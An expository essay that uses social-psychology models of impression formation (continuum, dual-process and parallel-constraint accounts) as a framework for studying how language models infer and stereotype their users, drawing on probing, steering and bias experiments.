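# Category-based and individuating impression formation as a framework for how language models infer their users

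## Judging a stranger and inferring a user: the basic terms

Impression formation is the process of judging another person from limited information. Social psychologists have long distinguished judgements based on the group a stranger appears to belong to from those based on what that particular stranger says and does. Fiske and Neuberg (1990), in *A Continuum of Impression Formation, from Category-Based to Individuating Processes*, put the two at opposite ends of a single scale. The distinction also applies to chatbots, whose replies often vary with the kind of person who seems to be asking.

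In an example from *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025), a user tells Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight chat model from Google, that he is a man. He then asks for advice about hobbies such as clothing design, and the model ends up inferring that he is a woman.

"Stereotyping" can mean either category assignment or category-based inference, and the term doesn't cover the alternative, individuated inference. In *category assignment*, the model goes from a cue to a group. For example, it might infer from clothing design that a user is probably a woman, because people associate clothing design with women. In *category-based inference*, it goes from the group to further traits, such as what a woman would want to wear or read. In *individuated inference*, it works from evidence about this person and treats group membership as at most one attribute among others.

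One of the questions that Neplenbroek and colleagues put to their models was what to wear to a black-tie wedding. Suppose the clothing designer asks this and gets a page about evening gowns. The model has assigned him to a category, wrongly, and has then inferred his wishes from the category. An individuated reply might pick up on the fact that he designs clothes. Perhaps he would like to cut his own dinner jacket, and he probably doesn't need anyone to explain lapels. (Real models are often more cautious than this. When the researchers read a sample of answers from conversations without stereotypical hobbies, all three of their models split the wedding advice into a part for men and a part for women.)

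The steps can fail separately. A model might correctly infer that a user is a woman and then give her advice that would suit the average woman but doesn't suit her. Or it might get her gender wrong but never use the guess, because she only wants help with a spreadsheet. Researchers who check only whether a model guesses demographics correctly will miss the first failure and may worry too much about the second.

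### Groups, persons and the evidence for each

Beukeboom (2025), in *Linguistic stereotyping in natural language*, defines a stereotype as people's cognitive representation of a social category, meaning their beliefs and expectations about what its members are like and how they probably behave. A stereotype can be flattering, and it can be roughly right about the average member. Prejudice is a negative feeling or evaluation directed at the group. Separating the two lets us ask whether a language model applies stereotypes without first settling whether it feels anything. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, likewise use "stereotyping" to mean applying a group's prototype to individuals regardless of the individual evidence, without implying any intention to discriminate.

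People rely on categories because they are informative. Placing a stranger in a group lets a perceiver apply beliefs about that group, including beliefs about things nobody has observed in the stranger. Beukeboom weighs this benefit against several drawbacks. Categorizing reduces a person to one dimension and hides the other groups they belong to. It exaggerates both the similarity among a group's members and the differences between groups. It also leads perceivers to overlook the situation, so a person's behaviour on one bad afternoon looks like character. A chatbot faces much the same trade-off. Someone who mentions being 75 and asks about exercise probably wants advice that takes age into account, even though some 75-year-olds are fit enough to run marathons.

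A *category cue* is anything that points to a group, such as a stated label, a name, a dialect or a stereotypical hobby. *Individuating information* is evidence about a particular person beyond group membership, such as their statements, actions and choices. *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate individuating information effects* (Rubinstein, Jussim and colleagues, 2024) defines it similarly, as information other than social category information. In that study, participants read about a man named Justin who has to buy two plane tickets to have enough room to sit, a category cue that points to his weight. Some also read that he is an overachiever at work and puts effort into his hobbies, which is individuating information that contradicts the stereotype that heavier people are lazy. Individuating information varies in *diagnosticity*, meaning how strongly it bears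 on the trait in question. Justin's record at work is highly diagnostic of motivation, while his taste in music would not be. Earlier experiments that Rubinstein and colleagues review found that the more diagnostic the information, the less the category matters.

A single remark can be both a category cue and individuating information. "I'm really into clothing design" is a category cue because of what people associate with the hobby, but it is also a fact about this user. Which role it plays depends on how the model gets from the remark to its conclusion. "I'm a man" is also the user's own statement, but it counts as a category cue because its content is a group label. Gemma's mistake was therefore partly that it followed the weaker of two conflicting category cues. A model that believed the user would have put him in the right category, but it would not yet have individuated him.

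### What a language model computes

A language model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The *context* is all the text the model can use at a given moment, including the user's earlier messages and the model's own replies. *Role-Aware Artificial Intelligence Across Augmentation and Automation in Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2026) describes generation as a loop in which the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the system samples one and adds it to the text. The loop repeats until the model produces a token that ends the reply.

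The model computes those probabilities from the context through a stack of *layers*, 32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 42 in Gemma 2 9B. For every token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, each list has 5,120 entries, none of them labeled "age" or "gender". Older dialogue systems used separate components to extract facts about the user from the conversation and store them in an external memory. A current model without such a memory can carry information from the remark about clothing design to the question about the wedding only through the text and the activations computed from it.

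In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for information about the user in the activations of Llama 2 Chat 13B. They found information about age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and called it a "user model". The term is more useful if it also covers behaviour, so here a *user model* is what a language model's activations and behaviour imply about the person it is talking to.

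Their main instrument was the *linear probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to read an attribute from activations. They added an unfinished sentence to the end of each conversation, "I think the age of this user is", and recorded the activations $x$ at its last token. They then fitted weights $\theta$ so that

$$p = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

gave the probability that the user belonged to a certain age group. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Something this simple can work because, as *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) notes, there is a large body of evidence that models represent many features as directions in the space of activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there to read. It doesn't show that the model uses it, and *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) found that the wording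 of these conversations predicts the same attributes almost as well with no language model involved.

*Steering* tests for use. The experimenter adds a direction to the activations while the model is generating and watches whether the output changes. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) writes the operation as

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the activation at some layer and position, $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets how hard to push. When Chen and colleagues asked their chatbot about getting to Hawaii, it suggested both direct and connecting flights. They then pushed its activations towards "low socioeconomic status" and asked again. This time the chatbot asserted that there were no direct flights.

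### Why a text predictor would infer anything about a person

Developers first train language models to predict the next token of existing documents, without identifying who wrote each one. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that good prediction still requires inferring properties of the author, and he illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten propositions that its single author believes. After a few lines, the best way to predict the next one is to work out which type of author is writing.

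Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles, with no information about authorship. A linear classifier could identify the author's type from the network's state at the fifth token of an article, with 98% accuracy on articles outside the network's training set. When he set the network's starting state to the average state for the first type of author, 89% of the propositions it generated were ones that this type believes. On the basis of these results, we can say that a machine "infers" something about an author when its internal state carries information about the author and that state shapes what it generates.

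Real text gives the same incentive on a larger scale. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a web forum thread means simulating its participants, with their goals, personalities and writing styles. Developers then turn the predictor into an assistant by formatting its input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and by training it further to give the replies they prefer. The user's messages are still text that somebody wrote. If the replies in the training data varied with who was asking, as human replies generally do, guessing who the user is helps to predict the reply.

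Models can make such guesses when asked, though not always well. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six models match written answers to three possible authors: a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. The paper reports that Claude Fable 5 labeled the teenager's answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials, while DeepSeek V4 did so in 4 of 42 and mostly chose the 28-year-old. The weaker models seem to have assumed that formal, hedged prose comes from older people. This is category assignment from style, and the cue was misleading for this writer.

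Andreas's argument explains why a model would infer something about an author, but leaves open whether it infers a type or an individual. In the toy encyclopedia, knowing an author's type is enough, because two authors of the same type have exactly the same beliefs. Real people differ within any group, and a good enough predictor would make better predictions by tracking those differences whenever the text reveals them. A model probably relies mostly on group-level regularities when the context is a single short message, and more on information about the individual as the conversation grows. This is a guess based on the training objective, and experiments are needed to settle it.

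### Why the difference matters to the user

The most obvious harm is wrong advice, as in the Hawaii answer. A traveller with little money may prefer a cheaper connecting flight, but direct flights exist regardless of income.

Models may also treat users unequally. Neplenbroek and colleagues collect evidence from earlier work that chatbots give longer and more detailed answers to users they take to be men than to women, and that their neighbourhood and college recommendations match the real choices of Black users less well than those of white users. In ordinary use, such gaps may be small. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, attached questions about salary, health, law, benefits and politics to real people's chatbot conversations. Where the recommended salary differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap between the two most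 distant groups averaged about $360, while recommendations in individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

Another problem is poor personalisation, which is harder to notice because the averages can look good. Models are commonly adapted to a user by putting a *demographic profile* in the prompt, a short list of group labels such as age, education and region. Zhong and colleagues point out that a model given such a profile can score well on average by predicting the *group centroid*, which is the group's average or median answer treated as a point in the space of possible answers. Its predictions would then correlate well with the group's answers but miss how each member differs from them. A user with unusual views for her age and region would get a chatbot adapted to her group's typical views instead of her own.

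### Telling the possibilities apart

What would one observe if a model's inferences about its users were category-based, or individuated, or neither?

The most direct test of whether an inference is category-based or individuated is to swap the group label and hold all other evidence fixed. The resulting change in the inference is the *label effect*. In category-based inference, the label effect stays large even when the conversation contains diagnostic evidence about the user, and two women who have said quite different things about themselves get much the same advice. Individuated inference depends on what the user has said or done, so the label effect shrinks as diagnostic evidence comes in. It need not shrink to zero, since group membership can still be a relevant attribute.

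Asking a model directly what it assumes about a user can miss some of those assumptions, because the model may decline to name the user's race and still act on a guess about it. In one conversation reported in *Reading Between the Prompts*, the user had mentioned stereotypically Asian interests but had not given an ethnicity. When asked for a story about the user at a festival "from my culture", Llama 3.1 8B included Korean street food and K-pop. A model's *revealed belief* is what its answers to follow-up requests imply it assumes about the user, and it is often better evidence than the model's direct answer.

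A model may also respond to topic or wording without inferring anything about the user. A *surface-cue response* is a change in output that topic or wording causes directly in this way. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* found that the topic of the earlier conversation predicted the models' advice much better than the user's demographics did. In its leading example, the salary that Qwen 3.6 27B recommends depends on whether the user had been discussing a job search or travel, and hardly at all on the user's age or gender. Because groups differ somewhat in what they talk about, an auditor who compared only group averages would see a gap and could easily attribute it to stereotyping. Revealed beliefs help to distinguish a surface-cue response from an inference about the user. If talk of travel had led the model to assume the user was wealthy, that assumption should also affect its answers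 to other requests where wealth matters.

A model can also make things up about a user. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) measured how often 12 recent models inferred more about fictional users than the evidence supported. The rate was 44.8% for users who fitted stereotypes, with 12.7 points coming from stereotypes and 32.1 from fabrication. It was 37.0% for users who defied stereotypes, so stereotypes do contribute to the error, though much less than fabrication does.

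A model doesn't have to behave the same way throughout a conversation. It could guess the clothing designer's gender from his hobby, ignore gender when he asks which sewing machine to buy, and rely on it again when the wedding comes up.

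## The continuum model of impression formation, stage by stage

People also shift between judging someone as a member of a group and judging them as an individual, sometimes within minutes of meeting them. Fiske and Neuberg developed the *continuum model* to explain when people make this shift.

Psychologists at the time had two rival accounts of how people form impressions. One, associated with Norman Anderson, held that a perceiver evaluates each of a stranger's characteristics separately and averages the results. The other, which goes back to Solomon Asch, held that characteristics change one another's meaning, so "determined" suggests something different in a nurse than in a debt collector. Fiske and Neuberg thought people can do either, or something in between, depending on the information they have and how motivated they are. They called individuating information *attributes*.

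### The stages

Suppose Ines has signed up for an evening course in web design. On the first night she notices Walter, who is about 75. *Initial categorization* happens almost instantly and without effort. She sees him as an old man, so she expects him to be kindly, a bit slow and bad with computers.

Ines categorizes Walter as old, though he is also tall and Portuguese. Moskowitz (2005), in *Dual-Process Models*, quotes Fiske and Neuberg's explanation that the feature used as the category tends to be one that comes first, is physically visible, is unusual in the setting, is already on the perceiver's mind or is related to her mood. Most people on the course are in their twenties, so Walter's age stands out. In a retirement home, Ines might have thought of him as the Portuguese man.

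The next stage is a check for *personal relevance*. If Walter is just someone on the far side of the room, Ines has no reason to think about him further, and she still sees him as an old man who is probably bad with computers. But the teacher pairs them to build a website for a joint mark, so Ines's mark now depends partly on what Walter can do.

This gives her a reason to attend to his attributes, which is the *attention allocation* stage. She also needs time and mental capacity. If she spends the evening trying to fix her own laptop, she'll learn little about Walter and keep her first impression of him.

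Once Ines pays attention to Walter, she first tries to fit what she learns about him into the category she already has. This stage is called *confirmatory categorization*. Suppose Walter asks her to repeat the instructions. The room is noisy and several of the younger students missed them too, but Ines takes the question as a sign that he can't keep up. If everything he does seems typical of an old man, she will stop at this stage without seeing him as an individual, though she may feel that she has got to know him.

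Then Walter opens the code of a page that won't load and repairs it in a minute. This doesn't easily fit Ines's idea of old men, so she moves on to *recategorization* and looks for a better category. She could choose a subtype, such as retired engineers, compare him with herself or a particular person she knows, or replace the age category with an entirely different one. She decides he must be a retired engineer, and now expects him to be methodical and good at maths. This is still category-based inference, since she has never seen him do any maths.

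Ines learns that Walter delivered post for forty years and taught himself to code last winter so he could publish his recordings of birdsong. He works fast, forgets deadlines and makes her laugh. Ines has no category that fits all this, so she falls back on *piecemeal integration*, considering his attributes one by one and combining them. His age still counts, but only as one attribute among the others. People may also reach this stage because the task requires it, for example when they screen job applicants.

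Anderson's averaging gives a simple way to write this last stage down:

$$I = \frac{w_0 s_0 + w_1 s_1 + \dots + w_n s_n}{w_0 + w_1 + \dots + w_n}.$$

Here $I$ is the impression, $s_0$ is the rating that the category suggests, $s_1$ to $s_n$ are the ratings that the attributes suggest, and each $w$ is a weight. Say Ines rates skill with computers out of 10. Walter's age suggests a 2, the repaired page a 9 and his self-taught coding a 7. With equal weights, she gives him a 6. A 25-year-old with the same record, whose age suggests an 8, would get an 8. The label effect is 2 points, down from 6 on the first night, when she had only age to go on. The formula doesn't describe the earlier stages well, because there the category also changes how she reads the attributes. (An old man who repairs a page may just have been lucky.)

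Ines might tell a friend about Walter at any of these points, and what she says will depend on how far she has got in forming her impression. *Public expression* is a separate step in the model, and she can keep her impression to herself.

The process can start again, in a stage called *further assessment*. When Walter misses two meetings, Ines pays attention again and tries to fit the news into her latest impression of him, rather than into the category "old man". She thinks of him as someone who forgets deadlines, so she infers that he probably forgot the meetings. If she then hears that he was in hospital, she will have to reconsider why he missed them.

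### The five premises

Fiske and Neuberg rest the model on five premises:

1. Category-based processes take priority over attribute-based ones.
2. How far a perceiver moves along the continuum depends on how easily she can interpret the person's attributes as fitting a category.
3. Attention to attributes is what moves her along it. The more she attends to them, the more individuated her impression can become.
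4. Her motives influence which process she uses.
5. Those motives work by changing how she attends to the attributes and how she interprets them.

The presumed reason for the first premise is that categories save mental effort and make social life easier to manage (Freeman, 2024, *Social categorization*). If motives work only through attention and interpretation, as the last premise holds, the joint mark shouldn't change Ines's view of Walter as long as his age is all she knows about him.

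### Experiments on fit and on dependence

In *Category-based and attribute-based reactions to others*, Fiske, Neuberg and colleagues (1987) tested whether the fit between label and attributes determines which process people use. In their first experiment, participants rated the likability of various occupations and, separately, of various traits. In a later session, they evaluated people described by an occupation and some traits. Separate typicality ratings confirmed that some combinations were easy to categorize and others were not.

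The researchers could then compare each participant's view of a person with her earlier ratings of the label and the traits. Suppose a participant likes artists but dislikes messy, moody people. If she likes a messy, moody artist, she is probably judging him by the label, and if she dislikes him, she is probably judging him by his traits. The correlations supported a continuum, with labels mattering relatively more for people who were easy to categorize and traits for people who were not.

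In the second experiment, participants thought aloud while they formed their impressions. They spontaneously checked whether the traits fit the label, and they used the traits more when the combination was hard to categorize. Some put the person in a subcategory, some made up a new category, and some compared the person with themselves. These reports are better evidence for recategorization than the correlations, because a correlation can't reveal an intermediate step. They are weaker evidence for initial categorization, which probably happens too fast to report.

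*Motivational Influences on Impression Formation* (Neuberg and Fiske, 1987) examined how motives affect the impressions people form. In all three experiments, participants expected to meet a young man with a history of hospitalization for schizophrenia, and learned about him from a written profile or a videotape. In the cover story, as Moskowitz describes it, participants had volunteered for a "patient reintegration" programme, in which they would work on tasks with patients preparing for life outside the hospital. The experimenters told some participants that they and their partner could win a cash prize if their team outperformed the others. These participants were *outcome-dependent*, meaning that what they got depended partly on someone else.

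In the first experiment, outcome-dependent participants based their impressions on the man's particular attributes, even under conditions in which people typically go by the label. They also spent more time on the information about him. According to Moskowitz, they took twice as long to form an impression as participants without a shared prize. (He attributes this figure to the second experiment, whereas Neuberg and Fiske report their main attention result under the first.)

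The second experiment tested the prediction about a perceiver who has only a label. When participants had no attribute information, outcome dependency did not change how they formed impressions. It also showed that the extra attention wasn't just a by-product of a more positive impression. The third experiment replaced the manipulation of outcome dependency with the goal of forming an accurate impression. Attention to the man's attributes again led to individuated impressions. The shared prize therefore probably works by making people want to be accurate, which makes them pay closer attention.

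In *Outcome dependency and attention to inconsistent information*, Erber and Fiske (1984) had already reported two studies with 102 undergraduates. Outcome dependency increased participants' attention to information that contradicted their expectations but did not change their attention to confirming information. Outcome-dependent participants also commented more on the other person's disposition while reading the contradictory items. Ines, with her joint mark at stake, should therefore pay more attention to the repaired page than to the request to repeat the instructions.

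### Accountability, time pressure and mental load

Motives can come from the person being judged, from third parties or from the perceiver, according to *Personality feedback and situational norms*. Its two studies concern the perceiver's own motives. In one, experimenters gave participants feedback about their ability to categorize or individuate people. In the other, they told participants which of the two was appropriate in the situation. The feedback influenced low self-monitors, who act mostly on their own dispositions, while the norms influenced high self-monitors, who adapt to the situation. Both the feedback and the norms changed how much attention participants paid to attributes that didn't fit the category and how much more information they requested.

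Third parties influence impressions through *accountability*, the perceiver's expectation that others will scrutinize her judgement. Moskowitz describes a 1983 study by Philip Tetlock on the *primacy effect*, the tendency to give early information more weight than later information. Participants who didn't expect to justify their impressions showed the effect. Those who knew beforehand that they would have to weren't affected by the order of the information, and they remembered more of it. Moskowitz cautions that accountability encourages whatever kind of thinking the audience wants. A perceiver whose audience shares her stereotype could have good reason to keep it.

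Time pressure has the opposite effect to the accountability Tetlock studied. Arie Kruglanski and Tallie Freund gave participants positive and negative information about a job candidate in varying order, and the first items influenced their judgments more when they had to judge quickly. Although neither result is specifically about group labels, a label is often the first thing a perceiver learns, so a general tendency to stick with early information would give it extra weight.

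The evidence on *cognitive load*, the mental effort taken up by another task, is harder to interpret. Fiske and Neuberg's model implies that a distracted perceiver will stop at an early stage, giving the category more influence and the attributes less. Galen Bodenhausen found in 1990 that people judge more stereotypically at the low point of their daily rhythm, which seems to fit. Klein and Sherman (2024), in *Measuring the Impact of Multiple Social Cues to Advance Theory*, point out that this result has several possible explanations. Tired people might use the category more, the attributes less, or both. They might even use both less, if their use of the attributes drops further than their use of the category. Klein and Sherman cite work by Russell Spears and colleagues for the view that load weakens both.

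Cognitive load can also stop a stereotype from coming to mind. *The dynamic interactive model of person construal* describes the step from category to stereotype as conditional, and refers to experiments by Daniel Gilbert and Gregory Hixon (1991). They found that mentally busy people were less likely to activate a stereotype, but more likely to apply one that was already active. The timing of the distraction would therefore matter. If Ines is busy when Walter walks in, she may never think of the stereotype, but if she becomes busy after thinking of it, she may keep relying on it.

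The more recent *When and Why are Social Categories Overused Relative to Individuating Information* used a Bayesian standard to test whether people give categories too much weight. In its six studies, participants made inferences about people from their occupations and other details. They did not consistently overuse the occupation, even under cognitive load. They overused it only when their mental resources were limited and they also had a background goal that made the category especially relevant.

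### Does the model require a fixed order?

Ziva Kunda and Paul Thagard, who proposed in 1996 that stereotypes and attributes influence each other simultaneously, objected to the model's apparently serial stages and to the priority it gives to stereotypes. In *The continuum model* (2018), a chapter that first appeared in 1999, Fiske, Lin and Neuberg restate the theory and correct what they regard as misreadings. They hold that it is compatible with both serial and parallel processing. Ines could take in Walter's age and his repaired page at the same moment, and the page could affect what "old man" means to her while the category affects how she reads the page. Fiske, Lin and Neuberg also think the two theories are closer than they appear, and that the continuum model contributes an account of how motives and attention determine which information people take in.

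Because this defence allows the mental steps to run one after another or all at once, evidence about their order can hardly refute the model. The model's substantive claims are mainly its premises, and researchers have tested some of those directly.

### Tests of the premises

*Re-examining dominance of categories in impression formation* (Monroe, Koenig and colleagues, 2018) tested two of the model's claims, using text descriptions alone and photographs combined with text. The first claim is that category information generally has more influence than other information, and the second is that fit with the category is a major determinant of how much each counts. The study found support for neither, and many of the effects it did find ran against the model's predictions. This is a serious problem for the model, since the 1987 experiment on labels and traits was meant to establish the importance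 of fit.

*Individuating Rather Than Group Information Dominates Evaluations of Members* reports two experiments, with 605 and 657 participants, on groups that participants had only just learned about. Individuating information clearly had more influence than group information, both on self-reports and on indirect measures, which are meant to capture more automatic evaluations. This held even though skin tone marked group membership and the instructions asked for impressions of the groups. But the finding may not carry over to categories such as age and gender, because people have a lifetime of associations with those.

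Klein and Sherman tested the assumption that group and individual cues compete, so that relying more on one means relying less on the other. They had 593 participants classify faces by gender or by emotion, and used a statistical model to estimate separately how much participants used each cue. When the task was to judge gender and both cues were clear, participants who used the gender cues more also used the emotional expression more (a correlation of 0.64, with a 95% credible interval from 0.29 to 0.92). When the task was to judge emotion, they detected no relationship, so neither result seems to show competition.

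The same data support one part of the first premise. The statistical model fitted much better when it assumed that people turn to the expression only when gender isn't enough than when it assumed the reverse, and this comparison included judgements of emotion. Klein and Sherman call their results preliminary, and a smile is rather weak evidence about a person. In the conference talk *Formally Testing the Theoretical Pillars of Person Perception*, Klein disputed the assumptions about load and accuracy as well as the one about competition, so the motivational part of the continuum model is also open to challenge.

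Some of the conflict goes away if we separate how quickly people categorize someone from how much the category affects their final judgement. Cloutier, Mason and Macrae, in *The perceptual determinants of person construal*, found that people extract a category from a face more efficiently than an identity. They tested this under good viewing conditions and with faces that were upside down, blurred or visible only briefly. Quinn and Mason found that people first categorize both familiar and unfamiliar faces by sex, but quickly reclassify the familiar ones as particular individuals. A category can come first and still have little effect on the final judgement. The first premise therefore seems fairly safe as a claim about how quickly people process faces, but doubtful as a general claim about what they end up relying on.

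The findings on outcome dependency require only that people who want to be accurate pay closer attention to information about the individual when it is available, not that categories dominate in general.

### Signs of each stage

Each stage implies behaviour that an observer could look for in any perceiver, human or not. The clearest signs come from varying one thing, such as the label, the evidence or the stakes, and seeing how the judgement changes.

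| Stage | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Initial categorization | A single category cue brings a whole set of inferences with it, including traits on which the perceiver has no evidence. Swapping the label changes the set. |
| Personal relevance | Higher stakes change the judgement when attributes are available, and make no difference when the perceiver has only a label. |
| Attention allocation | The perceiver spends longer on the attributes, remembers more of them or asks for more. The increase is largest for attributes that don't fit the category. |
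| Confirmatory categorization | The same ambiguous act gets a different interpretation under a different label. The label effect stays large although evidence has come in. |
| Recategorization | One misfitting fact changes many inferences at once, including some that have nothing to do with that fact. |
| Piecemeal integration | Each attribute changes the judgements it bears on and leaves the others mostly alone. The label effect is no larger than the effect of an ordinary attribute. |
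| Public expression | What the perceiver says about the person can differ from what its other choices imply. |
| Further assessment | The perceiver interprets new information in the light of its latest impression, so the same facts in a different order can lead to a different judgement. |

Recategorization and piecemeal integration are easy to confuse because the perceiver responds to individuating information in both. The difference is that recategorization also changes the perceiver's beliefs about traits the information doesn't directly concern. When Ines decided that Walter was a retired engineer, she also revised her opinion of his maths. If she had only added the repaired page to what she knew about him, she would have raised her estimate of his computer skills without changing her opinion of his maths.

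To establish piecemeal integration, an observer has to show that the label has little effect on the judgement and that the judgement changes when the attributes do. A small label effect alone isn't enough, because a perceiver who was too distracted to take in the label or anything else would show one too.

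## Rival accounts: separate modes or one parallel process

Fiske and Neuberg's continuum model places every impression somewhere on a single scale. Two years before they published it, Marilynn Brewer argued in *Advances in Social Cognition, Volume I* (1988) that people form impressions in two separate ways, each of which leaves a different kind of record in memory. Kunda and Thagard later proposed a single process that handles group membership and individuating information together.

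### Brewer's two modes

Someone who sees a chair usually registers that it is a chair and forms no impression of that particular chair. Brewer thinks people mostly perceive one another the same way. She thinks that when they do form an impression of an individual, they do so because of their own goals, not because people are special as objects of perception.

Brewer thought earlier researchers had missed this because they typically told participants about one person at a time. An impression built around the person then looks the same as one built around a category. Studies with several people at once had different results. In one she describes, Myron Rothbart and colleagues paired members of a group with traits. When there were few pairings, participants organized their impressions around the individual members. When there were many, they attached the traits to the group as a whole, and couldn't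 tell one member who had shown a trait repeatedly from several who had each shown it once.

Her model is a strict sequence, in which each stage begins only after the earlier ones are complete. Ines, the student who met 75-year-old Walter on a web design course, would start with *identification*. She automatically registers that he is there and places him by age and sex. She then checks, also outside her awareness, whether he is relevant to anything she wants. If he isn't, she stops there.

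Once the teacher pairs them, Walter is relevant to Ines, and what she does next depends on whether she is personally involved. If she isn't, she moves on to *typing*, comparing him with the types of people she knows until one fits well enough. If "older man" doesn't fit, she tries subtypes of older men. Brewer's example goes from "older men" to "businessmen" to a tight-fisted boss who is a stickler for detail.

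Typing therefore depends heavily on the starting category. Moskowitz illustrates this with a teenager who writes for *Rolling Stone*. People who first see a teenager will probably categorize him as a kind of teenager, a whiz kid. A rock band's manager who is told by phone that a writer is coming, but not how old he is, will start from "writer". In the continuum model, Ines could have dropped "old man" for an unrelated category, whereas Brewer's search moves only to narrower categories within the first one.

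When no subtype fits either, the perceiver can store the person as a special case of the category, with plenty of detail. Brewer calls this *individuation*, and her example is the first anchorwoman on an American national news programme. Viewers no doubt remembered a lot about her, but they still thought of her as an unusual newsreader.

The other way is *personalisation*, which requires what Brewer calls "some degree of affective investment". The person has to matter to the perceiver's sense of herself or to her goals. The joint mark might be enough for Ines, and so might finding that she and Walter have a lot in common.

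### The person under the type, or the type under the person

Brewer uses the sentence "Janet is a nurse" to explain what personalisation changes. A perceiver who types Janet stores her under a concept of nurses, while one who personalises her stores "nurse" as a feature under a concept of Janet. That feature contains only what is characteristic of Janet as a nurse, so if nurses in general are patient and Janet is brisk, it leaves out patience.

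The averaging formula can't represent this difference, because two perceivers could rate Janet equally kind, competent and brisk and still store her in different ways. But their inferences should differ when they learn something new about nurses. Suppose both read that nurses are now allowed to prescribe more drugs. The perceiver who stored Janet under "nurse" should assume straight away that she can prescribe them. The one who stored "nurse" under Janet would have to think about whether the change applies to the kind of nursing she does.

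Brewer uses "individuation" differently from Fiske and Neuberg. In her model it is still category-based, since the perceiver still sees the anchorwoman as a kind of newsreader. Fiske and Neuberg call a process "individuating" when the perceiver uses the target's particular attributes, which is closer to Brewer's "personalisation". *Individuated inference*, as defined at the outset, follows Fiske and Neuberg. A perceiver can therefore know many details about someone and individuate that person in Brewer's sense without making individuated inferences about them.

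In a commentary printed with Brewer's chapter, Roberta Klatzky and Susan Andersen thought the model organized many of the phenomena in a provocative way, but they took issue with its view of social categorization. One difficulty is that types can be very narrow. If a perceiver has met only one tight-fisted boss who is a stickler for detail, it's hard to say whether she has a type with one member or an impression of one man. The nurse example suggests an answer. However narrow a type is, a second person could belong to it, and the perceiver would expect him to resemble the first. Knowing Janet's way of being a nurse gives the perceiver no such expectations about anyone else. If experiments couldn't detect that difference, the claim about two formats would have little content.

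### One network for everything

Thagard and Kunda (1997), in *Making Sense of People*, describe their single process as *parallel constraint satisfaction*. A perceiver has many concepts that might apply to a person, including groups, traits and interpretations of behaviour. Some support each other, as "loving" and "kind" do, and others conflict. The perceiver has to accept some and reject the rest, subject to weighted constraints. Two concepts that support each other should be accepted or rejected together, and if two conflict, one should be rejected. It is often impossible to satisfy every constraint, so the best impression is the one that satisfies the largest total weight of constraints.

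No known method finds that optimum both efficiently and with certainty, so the theory uses a network that approximates it. Each concept is a node with an activation between −1 and 1. Links between concepts that support each other have positive weights, and links between concepts that conflict have negative weights. Nodes for facts the perceiver has observed receive strong activation from outside the network. All nodes start at the same low activation, such as 0.01, and update together repeatedly until they hardly change. A node that ends above a threshold, typically 0, counts as accepted.

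Several update rules would do. A common one first adds up the input to node $i$ from the nodes linked to it,

$$\text{net}_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, a_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of node $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link. It then changes the node's own activation by

$$\Delta a_i = \begin{cases} (1 - a_i)\,\text{net}_i - d\,a_i & \text{if } \text{net}_i > 0,\\ (a_i + 1)\,\text{net}_i - d\,a_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

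Positive input pushes the node towards 1 and negative input towards −1, and the push gets weaker as the node approaches the limit. The last term, with a small *decay* $d$, pulls the node back towards 0.

### A push, worked by hand

Thagard and Kunda's main example is an experiment that Andrew Sagar and Janet Schofield published in 1980. People who learned that someone had pushed another person tended to interpret the push as violent if he was Black and as jovial if he was White. The same mechanism works for any group with a reputation for aggression. Construction workers have more of a reputation for aggression than accountants do, so a push should seem more violent when it comes from a construction worker.

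The observed nodes are "construction worker" and "pushed someone", and for simplicity both stay at 1. There are three nodes to work out: "aggressive", "violent push" and "playful shove". "Pushed someone" supports both readings equally, and the two readings inhibit each other. "Aggressive" supports the violent reading and inhibits the playful one. "Construction worker" supports "aggressive". Let every supporting link have a weight of 0.2 and every inhibiting link −0.2, with a decay of 0.1. (These numbers are for easy arithmetic and don't come from data.)

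In the first cycle, "violent push" gets 0.2 from the observed push, 0.002 from "aggressive" and −0.002 from "playful shove". Its net input is 0.2, so

$$\Delta a = (1 - 0.01)\times 0.2 - 0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.197,$$

and its activation rises to 0.207. "Aggressive" rises by the same amount. "Playful shove" has two nodes against it, so its net input is only 0.196 and it rises to 0.203. That's a tiny gap, but the nodes now feed it back to one another. After the second cycle the violent reading is at 0.35 and the playful one at 0.28. The playful reading peaks at 0.29 in the third cycle, drops below zero in the eighth and settles at −0.57. "Violent push" and "aggressive" both settle at 0.83.

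For an accountant, the only change is that "accountant" inhibits "aggressive" with a weight of −0.2. The outcome is the mirror image, with "playful shove" at 0.83, "violent push" at −0.57 and "aggressive" at −0.83, even though the push itself has the same links in both cases.

### Evidence that competes and evidence that changes its meaning

In Anderson's averaging formula, adding the same evidence about two people from different groups can only shrink the gap between them. In the network, the effect depends on how ambiguous the evidence is. The table gives the final activation of "aggressive" in three versions of the example. In the third, the person calmly accepts an insult instead of pushing anyone. This behavior has only one obvious reading, so it links directly to "aggressive", with a weight of −0.6.

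| Evidence | Construction worker | Accountant | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation only | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| Occupation and an ambiguous push | 0.83 | −0.83 | 1.65 |
| Occupation and a calm response to an insult | −0.80 | −0.89 | 0.09 |

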